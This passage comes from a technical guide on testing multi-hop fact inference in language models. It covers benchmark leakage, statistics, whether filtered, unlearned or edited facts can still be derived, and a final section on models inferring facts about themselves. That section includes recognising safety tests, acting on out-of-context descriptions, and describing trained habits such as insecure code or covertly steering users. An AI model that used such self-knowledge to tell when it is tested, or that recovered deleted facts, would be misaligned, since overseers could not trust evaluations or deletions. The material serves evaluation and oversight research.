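| Group | Premises | Town where the person works |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration: 400 people at 400 companies | In training | In training |
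| Seen bridge: 200 more people, each at a different one of those 400 companies | In training | Held out |
| Unseen bridge: 200 people at the other 200 companies | In training | Held out |

The two held-out groups need separate scores, because a model may learn to chain only through companies it has practised on. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) found a very large gap in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*. They invented 100,000 people, each with a friend, an enemy and six other attributes, such as a birthday. The training data included a biography of every person and, for one group, two-hop statements, such as the birthday of a person's friend. Friends and enemies always came from the same group, so nobody in the other group served as a bridge in these statements.

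The researchers then fine-tuned the models on two-hop questions about three-quarters of the first group. In one version of the experiment, a small model with Llama's design gave these immediate answers:

| People | Single facts recalled | Two-hop questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| First group, not used in fine-tuning | 98% | 77% |
| Second group | 99% | 1% |

The researchers tried nine ways of writing the extra training data, and the second group never scored above 2%. They conclude that a model must see an entity in a two-hop context before it can chain through that entity. But their models had at most 774 million weights, and larger models have chained through new facts without such training when one premise was natural.

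The 77% figure may also overstate how much the model inferred. The pretraining data contained two-hop statements about everyone in the first group, so the model may have learned some of the answers directly from them. A conclusion is held out only if it doesn't appear at any stage of training, in any format.

### How link prediction benchmarks leaked their answers

For years, link prediction researchers compared methods on two flawed benchmarks: FB15k, taken from the knowledge graph Freebase, and WN18, taken from WordNet, a database of English words. Both contain many pairs of inverse relations, which were often split between training and test. A test question might ask for a more specific term than "feline" when the training data already listed "feline" as a more general term than "cat".

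Toutanova and Chen pointed this out in 2015. Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues (2017), in *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, measured how serious it was. They put the leakage through inverse relations at 81% for FB15k and 94% for WN18. They then wrote a program that does nothing except find inverse relations and turn training triples around, and compared it with their own neural network, ConvE. The table shows how often each ranked the right answer first:

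| Benchmark | Turning triples around | ConvE |
|---|---|---|
| WN18 | 95.3% | 93.5% |
| FB15k | 65.8% | 55.8% |
| WN18RR | 35% | 40% |
| FB15K-237 | 0.7% | 23.7% |

The last two benchmarks are the repaired versions. Toutanova and Chen made FB15K-237 by removing inverse relations from FB15k, and Dettmers and colleagues made WN18RR from WN18 in the same way. The simple program still scores 35% on WN18RR because the dataset still contains some symmetric relations, such as "similar to".

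Passing one leakage check doesn't rule out other leaks. Dettmers and colleagues also recommended the benchmark YAGO3-10, on which reversing triples almost never worked. *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (Akrami, Saeef and colleagues, 2020) later found that more than 63% of its test triples use one of two relations that largely duplicate each other, "is affiliated to" and "plays for". If the training data include the fact that a footballer plays for a club, predicting the affiliation takes little inference. RotatE scored 0.61 out of 1 on these two relations and 0.30 on the rest.

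They also found relations in FB15k that link every possible subject to every possible object. For example, every team in a sports league has the same playing positions, so a method can predict a team's positions correctly without using any information specific to that team.

The opposite mistake is to ask questions that no method could answer. According to *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (2020), the test set of WN18RR includes 212 entities that never appear in the training data, which makes about 6.7% of its test facts impossible to predict.

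A new form of the problem appeared in 2026 with knowledge-graph foundation models, which train on several graphs and then make predictions about graphs that are supposed to be new to them. *QORH* (Xu, 2026) compared the training data of one such model, GraphOracle, with 12 common test sets. For the 11 with a reported figure, 71% to 100% of the entities had appeared in the training data. One of these sets, FB-100, is meant to test wholly unfamiliar entities and relations, but GraphOracle had trained on 96% of its entities and all of its relations. The test sets were cut from FB15K-237 and WN18RR, and GraphOracle had trained on both.

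Overlapping entities do not prove that the model had seen the test facts themselves, and Xu was promoting a rival method. But a score from a test with this overlap can't separate memory from inference. *Reification as a Transferable Vocabulary* (2026) deals with the same problem in ULTRA, another foundation model, by grouping scores according to how much of each family of graphs a model saw in training.

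Tests of language models can leak in all these ways. In the example, "Lund is where Ann works" is an inverse of the target fact, and "Ann commutes to Lund" is nearly a duplicate. The tester should therefore search for any document that names both a test person and that person's town, whatever the wording. *KGATE* (Loire, Brière and colleagues, 2026) provides software that controls for these kinds of leakage in knowledge graphs. For text, a useful equivalent of Dettmers and colleagues' program would answer with whichever town appears most often in documents about the person, and the data leak if this program does better than guessing.

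### Step 4: write the documents

The training data must state each fact in many different ways, or the model may learn a sentence without being able to answer questions about the fact. Karmim and colleagues wrote five versions of every biography and changed the order of the attributes, because earlier research had found this variety necessary for reliable recall.

The training data should also include each fact in both directions. If the model has read only "Lund is home to Orlo", for example, the reversal curse alone could make the inference fail. When the test is meant to measure reversal, the tested facts should appear in only one direction, and other facts with the same relation should appear in both.

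Each premise belongs in its own document, because a model trained on both premises together can link the person directly to the town. Training software often joins several short documents into one long sequence, so the tester should check that the two premises don't end up in the same sequence. If a language model writes the paraphrases, the tester should give it one fact at a time, since it may add the conclusion if it has both.

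The example also includes 200 people who are customers of the companies in the unseen-bridge group. The training data therefore state 1,600 premises (800 employers, 200 customer relationships and 600 company locations) and 400 conclusions. With ten statements in each direction, that makes

(1,600 + 400) × 20 = 40,000 documents

### Step 5: train the model

Results can depend heavily on the learning rate and the order of the data, so several training runs are better than one. The tester should choose the settings using a separate set of chains, not the 200 test questions. Trying many settings and reporting the best result makes a high score by chance more likely. A model that guesses has about a 5% chance of getting 8 or more of the 200 questions right in one run, but about a 26% chance of doing so at least once in six independent runs.

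Fine-tuning may also store facts in a form that the model can repeat but not reason with. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, taught models that a person had become a citizen of a new country. The models could name the country, but not the head of state of "that person's country". Shi found that fine-tuning stores the new fact near the output, but the lookup of the head of state reads the country in the middle layers. Inserting the model's own representation of the new country at those layers largely restored that lookup.

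Shi's method for teaching facts, LEGIBLE, avoids much of this problem. It also improved results on the benchmark of Balesni, Korbak and Evans, where models had failed to combine two synthetic facts. So a model's failure after ordinary fine-tuning may come from the training method, and the tester should try another method or natural facts before concluding that the model lacks the ability.

### Step 6: check every premise

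A model can't chain facts that it can't recall. Calderon and colleagues offer a way to find out whether a missing fact was never stored or is stored but out of reach. They collect eight responses to each question and compute

grade = correct responses / (correct + incorrect responses)

leaving out responses that are too vague to judge. A grade above 0.5 is a pass. One pass on a task that includes the original passage is enough to show storage, but recall takes a pass on all four questions without it. The researchers put each fact into one of five groups, and each group calls for a different response if the fact is a premise:

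| Completes the passage | Answers immediately | Answers after written reasoning | What it suggests | What to do with the premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Either | Stored and easy to recall | Keep it |
| Yes | No | Yes | Stored, but recalled only with effort | Keep it only for questions with written reasoning |
| Yes | No | No | Stored but out of reach | Add more varied statements and retrain |
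| No | No | No | Not stored | Train for longer |
| No | No | Yes | Perhaps inferred from other facts, or guessed | Leave it out |

Calderon and colleagues never allow written reasoning in the passage tasks, because a model could then work out a fact it had not stored. Their results support the distinction between storage and recall. When models with built-in reasoning could reason in writing, they often recovered facts they had stored but could not recall directly. They recovered at most about 20% of the facts they had not stored.

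The distinction between storing a fact and recalling it matters more as models grow. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% in the 1-billion-weight model to 23% in the 27-billion-weight model, while recall failures became more common. Recall is also worse for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and could directly recall 84.6% of those it had stored. For the least visited pages, it had stored 94.5% and could directly recall only 63.3% of those. A tester who checks recall on famous people will therefore overestimate how well a model can recall obscure premises, which may be the ones that matter for safety.

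To answer a two-hop question, the model needs to recall each premise only in the direction the chain uses. In the example, it immediately recalls both the employer and the employer's location for 150 of the 200 unseen-bridge questions.

### Step 7: ask for answers with and without written reasoning

The tester asks each question twice, in separate conversations. In the first, the tester tells the model to give only the town, and in the second, to reason step by step. If the model mentions the company before the town in the first conversation, the tester marks the answer wrong.

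The answers with written reasoning are a check on the test itself. If the model gets 143 of the 150 questions right that way, it can interpret the question, apply the rule and recall the premises. If it gets only 20 right, the wording is probably confusing, and the immediate answers mean little.

Some commercial models reason before answering even when the user sees only the answer. The safest choice is to run an open model on the tester's own computer and limit each answer to a few tokens. With a commercial model, the tester can check whether the service reports any reasoning tokens, though it may not report all of them.

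A tester who collects several responses to the same question should count them as one result, such as the majority answer, because the responses are not independent tests.

### Step 8: ask for conclusions that should not follow

Models often extend a rule too far, so the tester also asks where the 200 customers work. Ivo may buy from Orlo, but Ivo could work anywhere. The prompt should allow "unknown" as an answer for both employees and customers.

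If the model places about 4 of the 200 customers in the company's town, it does no better than guessing, as it should. If it places 12 there, it has probably learned to connect a person with the town of any company mentioned alongside them. It is still combining two facts, but not by applying the rule about employers.

### Scoring 12 correct answers out of 200

A model that guesses among 50 equally likely towns should get

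200 × 1/50 = 4

questions right on average. The probability that it gets at least 12 right is

P(12 or more) = Σ C(200, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 12 to 200

where C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions from 200. The result is about 0.0008, or 1 in 1,300, so guessing is a poor explanation for the 12 correct answers.

This calculation assumes the questions are independent, so each of the 200 people has a different employer. If they instead worked at 50 companies, four at each, and the model always gave colleagues the same answer, the 12 correct answers would amount to only three correct answers about companies. A guessing model would get at least three of 50 companies right about 8% of the time, so this result would be weak evidence that the model was doing more than guessing.

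The next step is to separate the questions by whether the model recalled both premises. Suppose that 11 of the 12 correct answers are among the 150 questions where it did:

| Questions | Number | Correct | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both premises recalled | 150 | 11 | 3 |
| At least one premise not recalled | 50 | 1 | 1 |

The chance of getting 11 or more of 150 right by guessing is about 1 in 4,200, so the evidence is now stronger. The single correct answer in the second row is what guessing would produce. If six of the 12 correct answers had been in that row, the model would have been finding towns without the facts it needed, probably through a leak.

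To estimate how often the model really makes the inference, let d be the share of questions it answers by inference, and assume that it guesses the rest:

d + (1 − d)/50 = 11/150

This gives d ≈ 5%, or about 8 of the 150 questions. With so few correct answers, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 2% to 11%. The model can make this kind of inference, but it usually doesn't when it has to answer immediately.

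The model could have scored at chance and still made the inference sometimes. If it had answered 3 of the 150 questions correctly, as expected from guessing, it might still have been inferring up to about 4% of the answers. Ruling out a rarer ability would take more questions.

### Two further comparisons

Models rarely guess evenly, and the correct answers in a test set are rarely evenly spread. A shuffled-answer baseline accounts for both. The tester keeps the model's 200 answers, randomly reassigns the correct answers to the questions, and counts the matches. The average over several thousand repetitions is what the model would score if its answers had nothing to do with the particular question.

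In the example, this average is always 4, because each town is the right answer to four questions. But suppose that Lund were the right answer to 40 questions and the model answered "Lund" 60 times. The expected number of matches from Lund alone would be

60 × 40 / 200 = 12

and the model's score would be no evidence of inference at all.

If the model can make educated guesses, for example because a person's name reveals the country, the tester should shuffle only within groups. If the 50 towns lay in five countries, ten in each, a model that knew only the country would get about 20 of the 200 questions right.

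With an open model, the tester can also compare the probability the model gives the correct town with the probability it gives a town from another question. This can reveal a tendency too weak to produce the right answer. For example, the correct town's probability might rise from 2% to 10% while another town's is higher.

**A control model without one premise.** The tester trains a second copy of the model on the same data, minus the statements of where the 200 unseen-bridge companies are based. If this copy also gets about 12 questions right, the first model's answers did not depend on the chain. Suppose instead it gets 4 right, none of them among the first model's 12. If the missing premise made no difference, either model would be equally likely to be the one that got each of these 16 questions right, and the first model would get 12 or more of them about 4% of the time. This result is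 less convincing than the comparison with pure guessing, because the control's score also depends on luck. Training several control models would strengthen the evidence.

Another version of the test changes the premise instead of removing it, by randomly shuffling the towns among the 200 companies. A model that chains the facts should then give the new towns. Brière, Stosskopf and colleagues (2026) used a similar control for link prediction in medicine in *Benchmarking the impact of data leakage*. They shuffled which drugs treat which diseases, but kept the number of links for each drug and disease the same. One method's score fell from 0.27 to 0.02, which showed that it had not relied on the number of links alone.

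Even a clean result may not carry over to real use. When Brière and colleagues tested their methods on drugs for rare diseases, taken from an independent database, the scores dropped substantially. A tester who wants to know about rare, technical facts should therefore include some in the test.

### Common misreadings

The first three misreadings in the table make a model look better at inference than it is. The last two make it look worse.

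| Misreading | What really happened | How it shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut taken for inference | Some document or name links the person directly to the town | The control model scores as well as the first, or the model succeeds without recalling the premises | Search for documents that name both, remove them and retrain |
| Guessing by frequency taken for inference | The model favours towns that are often the right answer | The shuffled-answer baseline is close to the real score | Make all answers equally common, or measure success against the baseline |
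| Hidden reasoning taken for an immediate answer | The model worked through the steps where the tester could not see them | The service reports reasoning tokens, or accuracy hardly falls as the chain gets longer | Use an open model with a strict limit on answer length |
| Failed recall taken for failed inference | The model never stored a premise, or could not retrieve it | The model fails direct questions about the premises | Score only questions whose premises it recalls, and improve the training documents |
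| Unnatural training format taken for inability | Fine-tuning stored the premises in a form that the model can repeat but not use | The model recalls the premises and succeeds with written reasoning, but not immediately, although it can chain similar natural facts | Vary the documents and the training method, and repeat the test with mixed or natural facts |

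## Checking whether withheld or deleted information can be worked out

Overseers usually worry about facts that a developer has tried to keep out of a model. The developer may leave documents out of the training data (filtering), train the finished model to stop producing a fact (unlearning), or change the weights so that the model gives a different answer (editing). After any of these, the fact may still follow from the information that remains.

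### An old problem in databases

People who publish statistics faced this problem decades before language models existed. Denning and Schlorer's 1983 paper *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* gives the example of an engineering department with only one female professor. If the department publishes the total salary of all its professors and the total for the men, anyone can find her salary by subtraction.

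To protect her salary, the department has to withhold a harmless figure too. One early control refused any query about fewer than k people. It also had to refuse queries about more than N − k of the N people in the database, because subtracting their total from everyone's total gives the total for the few people left out. Denning and Schlorer therefore judge a control by how much useful information it withholds, as well as by its security and cost.

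The missing piece may also be in another database. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, joined medical records to a list of voters using ZIP code, birth date and gender, which puts names to diagnoses. The voter list covered five ZIP codes and about 100 years of birth dates, which allows

2 × 5 × 36,500 = 365,000 combinations

for only 54,805 voters, so many voters had a combination to themselves. According to Data Privacy Lab's *Identifiability Project*, the three items probably single out 87% of the US population. Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, later put the figure at 63%, using the 2000 census.

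*NCSC Technical Report*, written by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the US National Computer Security Center, describes three ways protected information can leak. In a deductive channel, a user can prove the secret from the visible data. In an abductive channel, the user could prove it by assuming a few further facts. In a probabilistic channel, the user can infer the secret with a higher probability than the owner of the data is willing to accept.

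Ashby and colleagues also criticise the common shortcut of considering only inferences from information in the database. Real adversaries use common sense and expert knowledge as well. The shortcut would be even less realistic for a language model, which has learned a great deal of both in pretraining.

### How much more has to go

Suppose a developer wants to delete from a model the fact that Ann is Bo's mother. The model also stores the facts that Ann is Cy's mother and that Bo and Cy are full siblings. Full siblings have the same mother, so the deleted fact would still follow from these two. The developer can block the inference by also deleting either of them.

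A third child makes this harder. Suppose the model stores five facts besides the target: Ann is the mother of Cy and of Di, and Bo, Cy and Di are full siblings. In the table, each pair of names stands for the fact that links them.

| Also deleted | Does it still follow that Ann is Bo's mother? |
|---|---|
| Ann–Cy | Yes, because Ann is Di's mother and Di is Bo's sibling |
| Ann–Di, Bo–Cy | Yes, because Ann is Cy's mother, Cy is Di's sibling and Di is Bo's |
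| Ann–Cy, Ann–Di | No |
| Bo–Cy, Bo–Di | No |
| Ann–Di, Bo–Cy, Cy–Di | No |

No single deletion is enough, so the smallest sets contain two facts. The set in the last row has three facts but is also minimal, because restoring any one of them would make the inference possible again. Of the two smallest sets, one removes all the model's information about Ann's children, and the other removes all its information about Bo's siblings.

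In this example, the developer has to delete enough links that no path connects Ann to Bo, because every such path supports the conclusion. Not all relations work this way, so a more general check is to repeat forward chaining on the remaining facts after each deletion.

The answer also depends on which rules are on the list. If the training data shows that Ann is married to Bo's father, a model can infer that she is probably Bo's mother, but the rules about siblings don't cover that inference. The model needs no other premise if it has learned that Ann is a woman and one of Bo's parents.

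### Filtering the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models trained from scratch on two versions of the same data, one unfiltered and one filtered to remove an area of hazardous biology. The filter flagged documents using a list of blocked terms, and a small classifier then reviewed them. This took about 0.83% as much computation as training the model. The paper reports that filtering kept the models from acquiring the unwanted capabilities and made them harder to tamper with later.

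Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also found that filtering out medical knowledge withstands later fine-tuning better than unlearning it does. They then added steps to pretraining on filtered data that train the model to assign lower probability to medical text. With these steps, a model with 1 billion weights needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did with filtering alone.

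These results concern how much a filtered model knows and how hard it is to teach it the rest, not whether it can work out a missing fact from related ones. OLMo 7B answered some two-hop questions although no training sequence contained both the subject and the answer, and the models of Treutlein and colleagues named cities from distances alone. *Position* (2026), which argues that alignment methods could also serve censors, states that a model cannot generate information absent from pretraining unless later training or the prompt supplies it. These examples show that the claim is too strong if taken literally.

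Some indirect evidence suggests that rebuilding does not undo most of the effect of filtering. Knowledge tests count inferred facts as well as memorised ones. Larger models are generally better at inference, so if rebuilding were common, filtering should lower their scores less. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that Rathi and Radford found the opposite, with filtering reducing performance on the unwanted subject more in larger models. But Rathi and Radford's largest model had only 1.8 billion weights, and an average score can hide a few facts that are easy to derive.

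A direct test would need three models trained on a harmless subject:

- Model A trains on everything.
- Model B trains on the same data without the target facts.
- Model C trains without the target facts or their premises.

The difference between models A and B shows what filtering achieves. If B does better than model C on the target facts, B is probably inferring them from the premises. The tester should replace any removed text with unrelated text so that all three models train on the same amount of text.

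### Unlearning a fact and its support

The simplest unlearning method is gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training in reverse to make the model less likely to produce a given text. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested whether such methods also remove the facts that imply the target. Let K be the facts the model knew before, U the facts it lost and R a set of rules. The method has deeply unlearned a target fact k if

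k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

where Ω is everything that forward chaining can produce from the facts that remain, including those facts themselves.

They score each method on recall and accuracy. Recall is the share of a minimal deletion set that the method removed, using whichever minimal set it came closest to removing. Accuracy is the share of all other facts that the model kept. In the example with Bo and Cy, a minimal set contains the target and one premise, so a method that removes only the target has 50% recall and 100% accuracy.

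Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, such as jobs and birthplaces, and wrote 48 rules about families. They fine-tuned four models with up to 8 billion weights on these facts. They then tested four methods of unlearning a single family fact, repeating the test for 55 facts.

No method reached 80% on both recall and the share of other facts kept. Gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B came closest, keeping 77% of the other facts when its recall was at least 80%. Removing the target alone did little damage, but deep unlearning of a single fact could require deleting more than ten facts. Most of the damage was to facts closely related to the target. On both Llama models, gradient ascent kept over 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family ones.

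Recall measures whether the target can be derived, so a model could fail this test even if it never makes the inference itself. This stricter standard makes sense if users can ask the model for each premise and combine the answers themselves.

Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, applied a similar standard to real facts from the knowledge graph YAGO. They chose 200 facts that Llama 3 8B had learned and 200 that Qwen 2.5 7B had learned. After unlearning, they collected related facts that remained in the model and gave them to another language model. Using only those facts, this second model rated from 0 to 5 how strongly they supported the fact meant to be removed. In most cases, unlearning measured this way was at least 20% less successful than direct questions about the fact had suggested.

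One unlearning method scored 0.96 out of 1 on Llama when the researchers looked only at the target, but 0.66 when the judge also considered related facts. The method also changed the model's answers on 85% of nearby facts that were irrelevant to the inference. So even very destructive unlearning can leave the model with enough related facts to infer the target.

Some of this support makes the target fact likely without proving it. In one case, the target was that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. The model still contained the claims that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place. These claims make the target a good guess, which Ashby and colleagues would call a probabilistic channel.

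### Choosing the cheapest deletions

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, automated the search for facts to delete. Their method looks for paths of facts that lead from the subject of the target fact to its object. It prompts the model for facts about each entity, and also checks the model's internal states for related entities missing from its answers. A second language model discards the paths that don't support the target fact. The method then adds up the model's confidence in each fact and finds the set with the lowest total that breaks every remaining path.

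The test used two models with about 30 billion weights and, for each, 100 facts from the Harry Potter books. For example, unlearning may remove the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but leave the fact that they have the same father. The table shows results for one unlearning method, which also retrains the model on facts it should keep. A forgetting score of 1 means that every supporting path in the test is broken.

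| Deleted facts | Gemma 4: forgetting score | Gemma 4: nearby answers unchanged | Qwen 3.5: forgetting score | Qwen 3.5: nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.39 | 93% | 0.56 | 95% |
| Target and all supporting facts found | 1.00 | 20% | 0.95 | 61% |
| Target and cheapest set | 0.58 | 84% | 0.88 | 89% |

Choosing carefully worked well on Qwen, but on Gemma much of the support survived. Every target also had at least one supporting path, but the search found none for 4% of the targets on Qwen and 7% on Gemma. Results got worse with more targets. The average score on Qwen across five unlearning methods fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200. A developer removing a whole subject would have far more targets than that.

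A model may also still use a deleted fact as a premise. For example, it may no longer state Tom Cruise's nationality but still name the continent his country is on. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* with six logical forms of question, measuring how far accuracy fell relative to the original model. One method, which subtracts the weight changes that come from training on the target facts, reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 59% on direct questions and 64% on chains of facts, but by only 28% on questions that require reasoning backwards from a false consequence to a false premise. Testing only the usual forms of question would have made the deletion look more complete than it was.

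### Editing a fact

A developer can also overwrite a sensitive fact with a harmless one. Early tests of editing measured whether the fact's consequences changed too. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built RippleEdits, a benchmark of about 5,000 edits. For example, if an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, the model should also say that Prince is that man's brother, and should include the man's profession when it lists the professions of Prince's siblings. Its answers about who Prince's mother and other siblings are should stay the same.

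Cohen and colleagues tried three editing methods on five models. The methods usually changed the chosen fact but often failed to change other facts that follow from it. Larger models did better, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked best.

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests edits with questions that need two to four facts. One question asks in which city the employer of WALL-E's creator is headquartered. The original answer is Emeryville, where Pixar is based. After edits that make James Watt the creator and move his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing, the answer should be Beijing.

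| GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights | Edited facts recalled | Multi-hop questions, immediate answer | Multi-hop questions, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| After editing with ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| After editing with MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

ROME and MEMIT change the weights in selected layers. The scoring is lenient because Zhong and colleagues asked each question in three wordings and counted it as correct if the model answered at least one correctly. GPT-J is also very weak by current standards.

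These tests count only the new answer as correct, so a failure could mean that the model gave either the old answer or an unrelated one. The difference matters to someone trying to hide a fact. Suppose a developer changes Ann's employer from Orlo, which is in Lund, to a company in Oslo. If the model still says that she works in Lund, the edit has hidden a premise but not the sensitive conclusion. An overseer should therefore count how often the model gives the old answer.

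Later work explains some of the failures. Shi found that fine-tuning can store a new fact too near the output for later reasoning steps to use it. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) tests edits to facts used in the first step of a question separately from edits to facts used in the second, which is sensible because the two steps may rely on different layers.

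Editing can also block an inference by accident. Nishi and colleagues trained a small model on facts about entities arranged in a ring. Changing one fact distorted how the model represented other entities and made it worse at inferring facts it had never seen. The distortion was greater when the edit moved an entity further around the ring. They saw similar damage in Llama and Mamba models after editing facts about the days of the week. If a model can no longer infer a target fact after an edit, the overseer should check that it can still make unrelated inferences.

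### Personal data

Deleting facts from a model's weights does little to stop it from inferring where someone lives when a user pastes that person's posts into the prompt, because the clues are in the posts. If the user gives only a name, the model has to combine separate facts it memorised about that person.

There is little evidence on how well models do this for private individuals. The unlearning experiments used invented families, fictional characters and entities from an encyclopaedic knowledge graph. They show that related facts often survive a deletion, but they don't measure how often a model combines such facts about an ordinary person. Models probably do this less often for ordinary people than for celebrities, because they are worse at recalling rare facts. Huang and colleagues also found that models extend baseless associations to new names, so a confident answer about someone's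 background may be a false guess.

Sweeney's work suggests a more practical risk, that someone combines what the model recalls with a public list. A birth date and a postcode may be enough to identify a person whose name the developer has removed.

Wu and colleagues note that data protection law, such as the EU's GDPR, can require the removal of a person's data. But in the family example, the facts that reveal who Bo's mother is include one about Ann and Cy. Deleting it to protect Bo also removes information about two people who may not have asked for any change.

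### How hard the inference is to make

Because models often fail to combine facts in an immediate answer, deleting the target may be enough to stop a casual user who asks for it directly. But users have other options, and an overseer can test them in order of effort:

1. Ask for the target fact in several forms, first with an immediate answer and then with written reasoning.
2. Ask for each premise in a separate conversation and combine the answers by hand.
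3. Put a missing premise in the prompt, or let the model use a search tool to find it.
4. Fine-tune the model briefly, without including the target fact, and ask again.

If the model produces the target at the first stage, it may have inferred it, or the deletion may have failed. To find out which, the overseer can copy the model and delete one premise from every known supporting path. If the copy can no longer produce the target but still answers similar questions, the model was probably inferring it. If the copy still produces the target, either the fact itself is still stored or the model can infer it through a path nobody has found.

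The later stages matter most for models whose weights are public, because anyone can fine-tune them and no one can monitor their use. Filtering gives these models some protection. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) estimates that a developer could train the missing content back in fairly efficiently, but that doing so would still be quite expensive for an adversary. That estimate is for restoring a whole subject, whereas deriving a single fact may take only one missing premise, which someone could find in seconds with a search.

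Some target facts can be derived from ordinary science that a model needs in order to be useful. Even the smallest set of deletions that would block the derivation then removes too much of that knowledge, so the developer has to rely on other safeguards, such as reading the model's written reasoning, though this may miss short inferences.

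## Checking what a model can work out about itself

The target facts so far have been about people, places and science. Others are about the model itself, for example that it tends to take risks, or that the question it has just received is part of a safety test. A model can use a description of "model X" to infer such facts only if it also treats itself as model X, and in many experiments the prompt identifies it as model X.

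### Four kinds of fact and the link they need

| Fact about the model | Premises that training data could supply |
|---|---|
| Which model it is | News about models, their makers and their release dates, and conversations in which an assistant gives its name |
| How it was trained | Papers, code and company documents about how developers train such models |
| How it behaves | Reports and stories about AI systems, and the examples of behaviour used in fine-tuning |
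| Whether someone is testing it | Papers and posts that describe particular tests |

Most pretraining text about language models describes earlier models, because people write about a model once it exists. This text therefore supports only rough generalizations, such as "a company's new model behaves like its last one". Developers supply more direct premises in later training, when they teach the model its name and how to describe itself.

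Suppose a model has learned that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German. It can answer questions about Pangolin, but to reply to its own users in German it also needs to know that it is Pangolin. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund and colleagues call this self-locating knowledge. They imagine the actor Brad Pitt waking up with amnesia and reading in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine. He won't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he may be Brad Pitt.

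Under one definition, a model is situationally aware if it knows in technical detail how developers train, test and deploy models like it, can recognise which of these stages it is in, and applies this knowledge to itself. According to *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), a 2024 benchmark called SAD tests for such knowledge with over 13,000 questions in seven categories.

An overseer can check the link separately from the description. Suppose a developer trains a model on documents about Pangolin and teaches it that its name is Pangolin:

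1. Ask which language Pangolin answers in. This tests recall.
2. Tell the model to reply as Pangolin, then ask about the weather. A German reply shows that it can act on the description.
3. Ask about the weather without mentioning Pangolin. A German reply now suggests that the model has linked the description to itself, provided that a copy with the same documents but a different name replies in English.

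### The chatbot that answers in German

Berglund and colleagues tested the second step in 2023, using GPT-3 and LLaMA 1 models that are now far out of date. Pangolin was one of seven invented chatbots, each with its own task. Another, Aardvark, gives a country's international calling code. The training data described the tasks but contained no examples of them. The researchers then gave the model 100 questions per chatbot, naming the chatbot in each prompt, and counted how often the model performed that chatbot's task.

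| Training data | How the prompt identified the chatbot | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | By name | 2% |
| One description per chatbot, repeated 300 times | By name | At most 6% |
| 300 paraphrases of each description | By name | 17% |
| Paraphrases, plus documents linking each chatbot to another label, such as its maker | By the other label | 9% |

The first three rows are for the largest GPT-3 model. The last is for a LLaMA model with 13 billion weights, which did best on that task. The researchers attributed the 6% to errors in the automatic scoring, so repeating a sentence taught the model nothing it could act on. Adding examples of three other chatbots at work did not help without paraphrases. When paraphrases were included, accuracy rose with model size in both families. Small models could learn to recall the descriptions about as well as large ones but were worse at acting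 on them.

An average of 17% over seven tasks is only slightly more than a model would get by mastering one task and failing the rest, so we can infer little from it about any single task. Replying in German was one of the easier tasks. With one wording of the prompt, GPT-3 models replied in German to most questions even when they first had to connect the company to Pangolin.

Text about real AI systems is often wrong or contradictory. In a second experiment, two invented news sources gave different descriptions of each chatbot, and for 40 of the chatbots, examples showed which source was right. The researchers then asked GPT-3 about 20 others. It gave the more reliable source's description 98% of the time when that source had always been right, and 92% when it had been right three times out of four.

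A third experiment shows why low accuracy is not very reassuring. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a LLaMA model to write film reviews as Pangolin, with the reward

R = positive tone + 10 × German

where positive tone runs from 0 to 1 and German is 1 for a reply in German and 0 otherwise. Nothing in the prompt mentioned German. A copy that had never read about Pangolin learned to write cheerful English reviews, and its reward levelled off at 0.94. The copy that had read the descriptions was replying in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps, and its reward reached 9.16. A model that acts on a description only occasionally may do so often enough for later training to reward it and make it a habit.

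### Describing a trained habit

*Tell me about yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reverses the task by training a model only on examples of a behaviour and then asking it to describe that behaviour. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts one result, in which a model fine-tuned to make risky decisions described its own attitude to lotteries as "risk-seeking". Another model, trained on insecure code, could state that its code was insecure, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). In both cases the model generalised from its own training examples, much as models identified the unnamed city from distances.

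Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the experiments on open models with 9 to 32 billion weights, training only a tiny adapter in one layer:

| Trained habit | What the researchers asked | Answers that fitted the habit |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a gamble over a sure gain | Whether the model prefers risk or safety | 100% |
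| Writing insecure code | Whether its code is secure | 85% |
| Getting the user to say "ring" without saying it first | Which word it wants the user to say | 66% |
| The same with "spring" | The same | 56% |

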